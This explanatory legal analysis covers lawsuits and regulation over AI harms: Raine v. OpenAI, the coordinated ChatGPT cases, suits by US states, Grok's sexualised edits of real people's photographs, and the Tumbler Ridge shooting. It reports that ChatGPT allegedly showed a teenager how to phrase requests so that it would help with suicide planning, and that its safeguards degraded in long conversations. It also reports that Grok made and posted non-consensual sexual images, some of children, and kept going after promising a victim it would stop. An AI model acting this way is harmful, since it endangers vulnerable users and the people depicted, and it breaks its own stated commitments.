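If the complaint is accurate, the consumer expectation test favours the parents, because few people would expect a homework helper to assist a child in planning his death. However, California's courts reserve this test for products that ordinary people know well enough to judge, and OpenAI could argue that the safety of a language model is a matter for experts. If the court agreed, it would apply the risk-benefit test, and the parents could propose a model that ends conversations about suicide or passes them to a person. OpenAI could reply that ending a conversation may leave someone with nobody to talk to. A jury would need evidence about how often each design helps or harms users.

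A claim for failure to warn has different elements. The plaintiff must show that the company knew of the risk, or could have known of it from the scientific knowledge of the time, that the risk was a substantial danger in a foreseeable use or misuse, and that ordinary consumers would not have recognised it. The plaintiff must also show that the lack of an adequate warning was a substantial factor in causing the harm, so the Raines would have to persuade a jury that they or their son would have acted differently if OpenAI had warned them.

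Plaintiffs can therefore bring product claims over foreseeable misuse. To defeat those claims by arguing misuse, OpenAI has to show that Adam used ChatGPT in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, not just in a way it had forbidden.

OpenAI also argues that product liability does not apply to ChatGPT because it is a service. If the court agrees, the parents can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that the company was careless. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, courts have begun to ask whether a particular software feature works like something product law already covers, such as a warning, a default setting or a safety mechanism, and to avoid deciding whether software in general is a product. The judge in Garcia's case took this approach when she separated Character.AI's app from the ideas its characters expressed.

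### When misuse excuses the maker

Under California's jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if the company proves that someone misused the product after it left the company's possession, and that the misuse was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. The misuse should then count as the sole cause of the harm.

Shared fault, which lawyers call comparative fault, is easier to prove but has a smaller effect. Suppose a man stands on the top step of a ladder, against the instructions but as the maker could have foreseen, and a badly designed hinge gives way. A jury puts his losses at $1 million and finds him 30 per cent responsible, so the maker pays him $700,000.

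| Argument | What has to be proved | Effect if the jury agrees |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT did not cause the death | The parents must prove that it was a substantial factor | OpenAI pays nothing |
| Unforeseeable misuse | OpenAI must prove that the misuse was extraordinary and the sole cause | OpenAI pays nothing on the product claims |
| Shared fault | OpenAI must prove that Adam was careless and that this was a substantial factor | The damages fall by his share of responsibility |

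The phrase "in whole or in part" in OpenAI's answer allows the company to argue either that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT was the only cause of his death or that it was one of several. Newspapers mostly reported the sentence as a claim that the death was his own fault, but if OpenAI proved only shared fault, it would still have to pay part of the damages.

Shared fault is hard to apply to a suicidal teenager. Under the jury instructions, jurors compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience, so they could not hold a 16-year-old to an adult's standard. They would also have to decide whether despair can count as carelessness when the complaint alleges that the product deepened it. American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide, and in negligence cases they often treat the suicide as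 an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. They have made exceptions, for instance where the defendant's conduct produced a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. OpenAI may do better with the causation argument, and with the evidence of Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, than with the misuse defence.

The wording of the misuse instruction also fits chatbots badly because it assumes that the product has left the company's possession, as a drill does when a customer buys it. ChatGPT stays on OpenAI's computers. Whatever Adam typed, the company's own machines received his message and then produced the reply.

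### Whether a ban shows that the company foresaw the use

OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm suggests that the company expected some users to try, since companies do not usually forbid what they think nobody will do. OpenAI also bars users from bypassing its safeguards, so it presumably expected that as well. On this argument, the rules that OpenAI cites against Adam are evidence that his conduct was foreseeable, and the complete defence fails.

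OpenAI can reasonably reply that foreseeing a kind of use is different from foreseeing that a particular user will defeat the measures against it. A maker of painkillers knows that small children try to open medicine bottles, so it fits a child-resistant cap. If a child saws the bottle in half, the maker can fairly call that extraordinary, even though it foresaw that children would try to open the bottle. OpenAI trained its model to encourage suicidal users to seek help, and it could argue that a user who deliberately got round that training did something comparable.

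The strength of the misuse defence depends on what Adam had to do to get round ChatGPT's safeguards. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT indicated what sort of explanation would allow it to answer, and that Adam then gave one. If so, he needed no skill or tools, and the safeguards were like a childproof cap that comes loose after a child has twisted it a few dozen times. OpenAI described a weakness of this kind on the day his parents sued, saying publicly that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training might degrade. That admission came after Adam's death and doesn't prove when the company learned of the problem. But long conversations were an ordinary use of ChatGPT, and a company that tested only short ones could have found the weakness by testing longer ones.

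A ban can also serve as a warning. A label reading "do not stand on this chair" warns buyers that standing on it may be dangerous, and a buyer who ignores it carries some of the blame. OpenAI's rule is a poor warning. A warning should describe a danger that people might not otherwise recognise, and everybody already knows that suicide is dangerous. Users and parents were less likely to know that a chatbot might encourage someone to withdraw from his family, or that its safeguards could weaken as the conversation went on. A ban on self-harm in a usage policy mentions neither risk. It also reaches few parents, who have no reason to read the policy for an account they may not know exists.

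A company's rule against a use does not by itself prove the company liable for that use. Companies could fairly complain if it did, since the easiest response would be to stop writing rules. If a jury finds that OpenAI foresaw the use, the company loses one defence, but it can still win by showing that its design was reasonable, that its warnings were adequate or that ChatGPT did not cause the death. A ban may even help show that the design was reasonable, as evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, provided that it also did something to enforce the ban.

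### What OpenAI's systems could see

OpenAI's software processed each of Adam's messages, and the company says in its usage policies that it monitors and enforces its rules. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and gave 23 messages a score above 90 per cent. The flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

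A single flagged message is weak evidence that someone is at risk. OpenAI later estimated that about 1,500 users in every million show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If that many are at risk, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would correctly flag 1,350 people per million and wrongly flag 9,985. Only about one flagged person in eight would be at risk. If OpenAI closed an account or telephoned a family after every flag, it would mostly be intruding on people who were not at risk, such as novelists, nurses and people who had made a bad joke.

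Hundreds of flags on one account over several months are much stronger evidence than flags in a single conversation. A nurse might set off the classifier once while discussing her work, but she would seldom set it off more often every week while also making personal disclosures. Short of calling the police, the company could have used the pattern to make the model more cautious, to refuse certain information whatever reason the user gave, or to ask a trained person to look at the account.

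OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam to help more than 100 times. That figure is good evidence that the safeguards worked part of the time, and a jury may find that they did more than many people in his life had done. But the referrals depended on detecting a risk, so the figure is also evidence that the model detected one more than 100 times in one person's conversations. By perhaps the tenth referral, his behaviour was foreseeable in the ordinary sense, even if OpenAI could not have predicted it when he opened the account.

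If OpenAI's own software was flagging Adam's messages as he sent them, as alleged, the company can hardly call his use unforeseeable. The argument that he got round the safeguards is also weaker for ChatGPT than it would be for a medicine bottle, because a bottle can't detect that someone is sawing it open. The alleged flags do not show that any employee read the messages or knew who Adam was, or that a different response would have saved him.

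### Negligence and other people's misuse

Legal scholars disagree about how far developers should be liable for what users do with AI. Some, such as Gabriel Weil, favour strict liability for the most advanced systems. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gives a qualified defence of the negligence standard. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that a flexible duty to take reasonable care suits models that can act as speakers, tools and agents in almost any field.

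His argument about misuse rests partly on benefits that the developer can't collect. If a chatbot explains a medicine clearly to a million people, most of the value goes to them and their families, and the company receives only a small part of it in subscriptions. If the company had to pay for every harm that users did with the product, however careful it had been, it would bear much of the cost of a risky ability while keeping little of the benefit. It might then withhold an ability that did far more good than harm. Negligence law avoids this by holding the company liable only if it failed to take reasonable precautions.

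The usual objection is that carelessness is hard to prove, because a bereaved family can't easily show which decision in training a language model was unreasonable, and the company holds nearly all the evidence. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that courts borrow a rule from product law. If a new car's brakes fail on the first drive, a jury may infer that they were defective even if nobody can identify the faulty part. He would let a plaintiff reach the jury on the same kind of inference when a model's behaviour resembles a person's crime or intentional wrong, or when it clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety.

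Raine seems a natural case for such a rule, because deliberately encouraging or assisting a suicide is a crime in California. The two sides could still dispute misuse. OpenAI could argue that a model has not malfunctioned when it responds to a user's false explanation as if it were true, just as a pharmacist is not at fault for filling a skilfully forged prescription. The parents could answer that a pharmacist who had already referred the same customer to a crisis line 100 times would check the prescription more carefully.

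Ramakrishnan also wants courts to extend the duty of care to some emotional and financial injuries, which they are reluctant to compensate in negligence cases. This would make little difference to the Raines, whose son died, but it could matter a great deal to people who survived and say ChatGPT led them into delusions.

Ramakrishnan acknowledges that any kind of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate risks, since they may have to pay for the ones they know about. OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis were useful to the public, but plaintiffs' lawyers can now quote them. Similarly, Adam's parents could cite the flags on his account only because OpenAI scored his messages. Courts can reduce the problem by considering what a company should have known as well as what it did know, so that ignorance is no defence. Ramakrishnan doubts that this is enough, and concludes that the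 government or independent experts need to check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt.

### The coordinated proceeding

In November 2025, seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California and asked the courts to handle their cases together with the Raines'. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog run mostly by law professors, summarises their petition. Five of the eight cases concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Four included claims of negligence per se, in which breaking a law that protects people can replace proof of carelessness.

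The petitioners alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to foster dependence, citing its memory for intimate details, humanlike manner, flattery, constant availability and tendency to prolong conversations. Some of the surviving plaintiffs say ChatGPT drew them into delusions. A misuse defence is hard to apply to them because no rule forbids users from discussing a theory with ChatGPT and believing its praise. OpenAI would have to argue about causation or the design itself.

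On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition, which by then covered 12 cases. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it, but does not give their reasons. The order halted all 12 cases until the courts had assigned a judge to manage them. In the meantime, the parties could not file motions about evidence or challenge each other's pleadings. The Raines had more to lose from a delay because they had sued more than two months before the other petitioners and already had OpenAI's answer.

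Coordination puts the cases, officially *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431, before one judge, but they remain separate claims. Each family still relies on its own facts and would receive its own damages. The judge can decide shared questions once, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, and the parties can share evidence about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. This evidence may matter even if OpenAI wins, since Chambers notes that software companies may have to disclose internal tests and risk assessments long before a trial.

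Judge Ethan Schulman now manages the proceeding, in which Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, is also a defendant. In August 2026 he appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, another to handle communications and a steering committee of six, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* counted 19 cases at about that time. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that there were 33 by 1 December, and that a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

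One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, a year after Adam. He too had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. No court has tested these allegations, and people can hide their distress from their families. But if OpenAI pleads unforeseeable misuse here, it will have more difficulty than in Raine, because by the spring of 2026 it had faced the Raines' suit for months, introduced parental controls and published estimates of how many users were in crisis.

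The rulings so far have been about procedure. In April 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused to pause a related suit over a murder-suicide because he doubted that the state cases would settle every claim in it, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. OpenAI may therefore have to defend the same model before state and federal judges, who could reach different conclusions.

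### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that they coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and many identical passages. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

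The Raines say that ChatGPT was dangerous and that it caused a death. The states mainly allege that OpenAI had no good basis for telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe. They cite suicides, violence, dangerous medical advice and delusions as evidence that those statements were wrong. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has added a claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents.

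The misuse defence matters much less in such a case. State consumer laws generally let an attorney general seek penalties and court orders without proving that a false claim caused a particular injury, so the states don't have to show why any one user died. For example, a furniture maker that advertises an untested chair as safe to stand on can break the law before anyone falls. Section 230 should not help OpenAI either, because the company made the statements at issue itself.

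The states face other difficulties. A court may treat a broad promise, such as a commitment to safety, as general praise that no reasonable customer relies on. Some of the complaints' examples fit that description, including OpenAI's history as a non-profit and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Few parents can have chosen ChatGPT for those reasons. The claim that the app suited children from the age of 12 or 13 is more specific, and a parent might well have relied on it. OpenAI can also point to its published warnings, although a warning deep in the terms of use may not correct the impression left by an app store rating.

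In Raine, OpenAI cites its rule about minors to show that Adam was not supposed to use ChatGPT without permission. The states, in their cases, cite the app's age rating as part of a false appearance of safety. If the rating presented the app to parents as suitable for a 16-year-old, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen a 16-year-old using it without asking them.

Any penalties the states win would normally go to them, not to bereaved families. A court order could also leave the chatbot unchanged, because OpenAI might comply with a ruling about misleading statements by promising less.

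## Grok and sexualised images of real people

People who used Grok to undress women and children in photographs harmed the people pictured, who had not asked the chatbot for anything, rather than themselves. In Raine v. OpenAI, by contrast, the person accused of misusing ChatGPT was the one who died.

Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which by then also owned the social network X. The chatbot has its own app and website, but people can also use it publicly by mentioning its account in a post on X. It then posts its reply, including any image, in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites research showing that people mostly call on Grok for information, fact-checking and debate.

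### What xAI allowed and what it forbade

xAI permitted more sexual material than its main rivals. In 2025 it added a "spicy" mode to Grok's video generator. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, links to an announcement that presented the mode as an expansion of creative freedom. The company's acceptable use policy nevertheless prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children.

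Grok therefore had to make erotic pictures of invented adults and refuse to make them of real ones. A model may struggle to tell whether someone is real from a written description, but this is much easier when the user supplies a photograph.

### From the editing feature to the restrictions

X gave users a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December 2025, according to Newswav. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses, and it posted the results publicly. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote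 under a picture of herself.

On 8 January, X limited image-making by Grok's public account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. People who did not pay could still edit photographs, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). On 14 January, X announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. It also blocked some functions in countries where such images are illegal.

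These measures left gaps. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate pictures of real people in swimwear the next morning. Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Many of the old pictures also stayed up. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualised images*, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children that researchers had found in one sample were still online on 15 January.

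### How many images there were

The best-known estimate comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organisation. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research on hate speech, but a court dismissed the suit, and X appealed. Three other counts used different methods. Conger and colleagues produced one for the *New York Times*. Bouchaud examined an earlier week in *Grok Unleashed* for the research group AI Forensics. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted a single day's images for Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

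| Source | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% of all images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
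| Oh, for Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | Images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 an hour sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Center's raw counts, including 12,995 sexualised images in the sample. If the sample was random, these counts imply a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points either way in the sexualised share, or roughly 30,000 images in the total of three million. The figure for children is less precise, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, because it rests on only 101 images.

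Classification errors could affect the estimate more than sampling error. The Center used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to label the images and reported an F1 score of 95 per cent, according to Red Hot Cyber. An F1 score combines the proportion of the model's "sexualised" labels that were right with the proportion of sexualised images it found, so it can't show whether the model counted too many or too few. If 91 per cent of those labels were right and the model found 99 per cent of the sexualised images, for example, the true total would be about 2.8 million. The researchers checked every image of a child by hand, which makes false alarms less likely in that category, although the model may have missed some.

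Definitions explain much of the difference between the estimates. The *Times* counted only women and was deliberately cautious, whereas the Center also counted men and children and treated underwear, swimwear and sexual positions as sexualised. Bouchaud's 2 per cent covers young people in any sort of image, so it does not contradict the Center's half of one per cent. LexisNexis reports that the Center did not say how many of its three million images lacked the subject's consent. Some may have shown invented people or users who wanted a picture of themselves. Three million is therefore too high as a count of abusive images, but even a small fraction of that would be a great many for eleven days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

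### Why xAI could have expected this

People had been making such pictures for years with "nudify" apps, which are sold for undressing people in photographs. Fontana and colleagues point out that this used to take four steps: finding a suitable program, uploading a photograph of the victim, generating the image in private and then publishing it somewhere else. On X, the photograph was often already in the thread, and Grok generated the image and published it in its reply. Someone who would never have looked for a nudify app could do this in a few seconds under a stranger's holiday picture.

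Those apps showed that many people wanted to undress others in images without asking. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that non-consensual AI images were a problem on X well beyond Grok, and that X had blocked research into them by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch.

There had also been warnings about Grok itself. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Grok was answering public requests on X to undress women in photographs. That August, Grok's new "spicy" mode produced topless video of Taylor Swift for a journalist at The Verge who had not asked for nudity. These reports gave xAI good reason to expect such use when it released an easier editing feature in December.

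Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the *Washington Post* and cited by Vergnolle. One estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. X had published three annual reports on its platform's risks, as European law requires. None mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

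### What other companies' tools refused

Reuters journalists tested Grok after the January restrictions and found that it still made sexualised images of people when told that the subjects had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeats this finding. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same requests from the journalists.

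Those companies' safeguards sometimes failed. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that people were using Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. But neither program published its output under the victim's own post, so each failure spread less widely. The refusals in the Reuters test show that competitors of similar ability could turn down such requests while still offering image editing to the public.

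### The user who asks and the company that makes the picture

In early January, X's safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Musk added that Grok makes images only when users ask for them and refuses anything illegal. In a post that Taylor Wessing quotes, he wrote that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts led to something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports that he also denied knowing of any "naked underage images". That denial does not cover images of children in underwear or swimwear, which the Center includes in its count of sexualised images.

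The users are clearly responsible, because they chose a victim and knew what they wanted, and the law can punish them. Masnick and Bode, who write for the website Techdirt, say police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. In July 2026 xAI sued a user over such material, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).

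But the users' guilt does not clear the company. Suppose a print shop paints a naked picture of a customer's neighbour for any customer who asks, then hangs it in the shop window. The customer has behaved badly, but the shop painted and displayed the picture. Likewise, xAI's model made each image on the company's computers, and Grok's own account published it. Section 230, which OpenAI invoked in Raine, fits poorly here for the same reason. People also obtained millions of these pictures with short, plain requests, so hacking does not explain them.

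Fontana and colleagues provide some evidence on how much punishing users could achieve. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after the restrictions, they collected about two million public conversations with Grok and examined some 50,000 in which it had produced an image. They used a language model to flag suspicious conversations, and one researcher checked each by hand. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05 per cent, a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok made it. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person shown, so consent was possible. Excluding them lowers the figure to 2.94 per cent.

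Nine people accounted for a fifth of the cases, and the 170 people who made repeat requests accounted for 56 per cent. X could have prevented many of the images by suspending these users early. But the other 669 people appeared only once, so penalising them afterwards would not have protected their victims. Fear of the law may not deter them much either. A study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, cited by Fontana and colleagues, found that a new American regulation had not reduced activity on three forums for making such images.

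The 3 per cent can't be compared directly with the Center's 65 per cent, because the Center counted every sexualised image, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests for intimate pictures of real people. They also could not retrieve the images from about 1,400 conversations, some of which X may have removed. Their study still shows that the abuse continued on the public account more than a month after X had announced that it would stop. Four fifths of the people targeted appeared to be women. The researchers classified nearly a quarter of the targets as private individuals, but that proportion is uncertain because their model often confused private people with minor online personalities.

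### What it would cost to remove the feature

A chatbot that ends a conversation about suicide may hurt the user, but one that refuses to undress strangers in photographs does no comparable harm. Some people would lose a harmless use, such as seeing how they would look in a swimsuit, and a satirist might have to draw a politician without Grok. Grok could still make other edits, such as removing a lamp post from a wedding photograph.

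Keeping the feature but filtering requests has proved harder. Fontana and colleagues found that users often reach a sexualised image through several small changes, each of which might look innocent on its own. A filter therefore has to assess the whole conversation, including the pictures in it. Until its filters could do that reliably, X could have taken the blunt but easy step of stopping the public account from editing any photographs of people.

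X first chose to charge for the feature. That reduced the volume, and payment details may help the police identify offenders. But in an audit of 43 incidents, cited by Fontana and colleagues, the researcher Lefkowitz argued that X had found a way to earn money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

Evidence from later in the year suggests that the problem persisted. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that explicit AI-generated pictures were still available on Grok's platform. Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) reported that in September the Canadian Center for Child Protection found the chatbot was still generating banned content.

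### The regulators

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest. PoliticsHome reports that both had blocked Grok by the second weekend of January. Both restored access within weeks, after X promised safeguards. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February. They suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January into whether the company behind X assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate steps to keep people from seeing it and removed it quickly (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

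Ofcom narrowed the investigation on 14 October. It had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, but this had little to do with Grok, and X corrected it. The regulator set aside the duties that specifically concern children's access to harmful content and focused on illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material. By then it had made no provisional or final finding against X.

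The investigation also leaves out xAI, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* reports. The duties at issue apply to services where users encounter one another's content. Ofcom can therefore examine X, where the pictures appeared, but the case does not cover xAI, which trained the model, although both companies had the same owner.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X may have had to send the Commission a risk assessment of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform. This approach avoids much of the argument about users' responsibility, because X can be at fault for releasing the feature without assessing its risks, no matter who typed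 the requests.

Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok whether it is part of X or a separate but related system. Otherwise, a platform could escape scrutiny of its riskiest feature by leaving it out of its reports. As of 3 December 2026, the Commission had not reached a decision. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect that week, but Vergnolle doubts that a new rule will help much if the Commission does not enforce the existing ones.

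### St. Clair v. xAI and the victims' position

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. She alleged that Grok kept making sexualised pictures of her after she objected and it replied that it would stop, and that one was based on a photograph of her at 14. If she is right, xAI's own product had recorded her refusal. xAI moved the case to a federal court and sued her in Texas, arguing that she had accepted terms of service that required her to bring any claim there.

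Those terms could decide which court hears St. Clair's case, but they do not give anyone permission to undress her in images. She had accepted them only because she used the company's services, which many victims had not done. Red Hot Cyber describes users altering ordinary school photographs of girls to show them in bikinis. A schoolgirl without an account has no contract with xAI, so the company can't hold her to a clause about courts, arbitration or limits on its liability.

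The defence that OpenAI raised in Raine would also help xAI little against such a claim. xAI can't reduce the damages by arguing that the victim was careless, because posting a photograph of oneself is not careless in any relevant sense, and somebody else may have posted it. It can argue that the user who made the request should pay, but American product law has long let bystanders sue manufacturers. For example, a pedestrian can sue a carmaker when a stranger's brakes fail. The victim would still have to persuade the court that the image tool was a defective product, and that a safer design would have refused the request.

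## Violent users and the duty to warn

Some people talk to a chatbot while they plan violence, and the company may have signs of danger before they hurt anyone. Two shootings have led to lawsuits over what OpenAI should have done about such signs. In the Canadian case, OpenAI staff reviewed the attacker's ChatGPT account months before the shooting and did not tell the police. In the Florida case, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have noticed the danger, while OpenAI says it could not have known.

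### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had closed her account in June 2025 for breaking its usage policy. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI sixteen days after the attack. An automated system had flagged the account, and human reviewers had then considered whether she had broken the policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI did not refer her because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

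The conversations described violent scenarios, and employees discussed whether to alert the police, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* reports that about a dozen employees took part and that some wanted to call the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson represents the Raines, so it is not a neutral source. British Columbia has since sued too, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

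If the province can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to present the decision as a routine application of its rule. That proof would not show that the employees who wanted to call the police were right on the evidence they had. Staff may have argued for reporting other users who never hurt anyone, and the public would not have heard about those arguments.

OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company also told the *Globe and Mail* that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. The word "imminent" excluded many dangerous users, because someone can be dangerous for months without having chosen a day to attack. Eight months passed between Van Rootselaar's ban and the attack. Reviewers could therefore have believed that Van Rootselaar was dangerous and still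 followed the rule by not contacting the police.

American law may have encouraged this caution. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts what some online services may disclose about their users' messages. It allows, but doesn't require, them to tell the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury makes disclosure necessary.

Banning Van Rootselaar achieved little, because she opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found the account only after her name became public. A ban enforces the company's rules, but it doesn't protect anyone from a person who can sign up again, and staff may lose track of someone they had reason to watch.

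### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. OpenAI had also made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, she said, the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and periodic checks of the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence.

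OpenAI had begun this work with experts "several months" before the letter, and so before the attack. If the looser criteria were already in force by then, the company could have applied them to accounts it had closed for violence under the old criteria, a much smaller task than searching all its users' conversations again. O'Leary does not mention any such review.

Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", the German broadcaster DW reported. Neither the apology nor the new criteria prove that OpenAI was negligent in 2025. If courts treated improvements as admissions of fault, companies would have a reason not to make them.

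### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Relatives and survivors have filed dozens of suits against OpenAI in a federal court in California, alleging that it was negligent in not reporting the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations. Plaintiffs in several new cases claim that the company could have prevented the shooting, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share that history with the government.

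OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. In its motions, quoted in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company says that the witnesses and records are there, and that the shooting raises questions about the province's police, schools, mental health treatment and firearms regulation. The list suggests that OpenAI would argue that other people also had chances to intervene. The plaintiffs can answer that their main complaint is about a decision by a Californian company, and that the company holds the evidence about that decision.

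On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all of Van Rootselaar's chat logs secret, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She ordered the release of the documents on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, which the parties must discuss separately. She rejected the plaintiffs' request to black out possible sexual content. She wrote that one of the central issues is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health.

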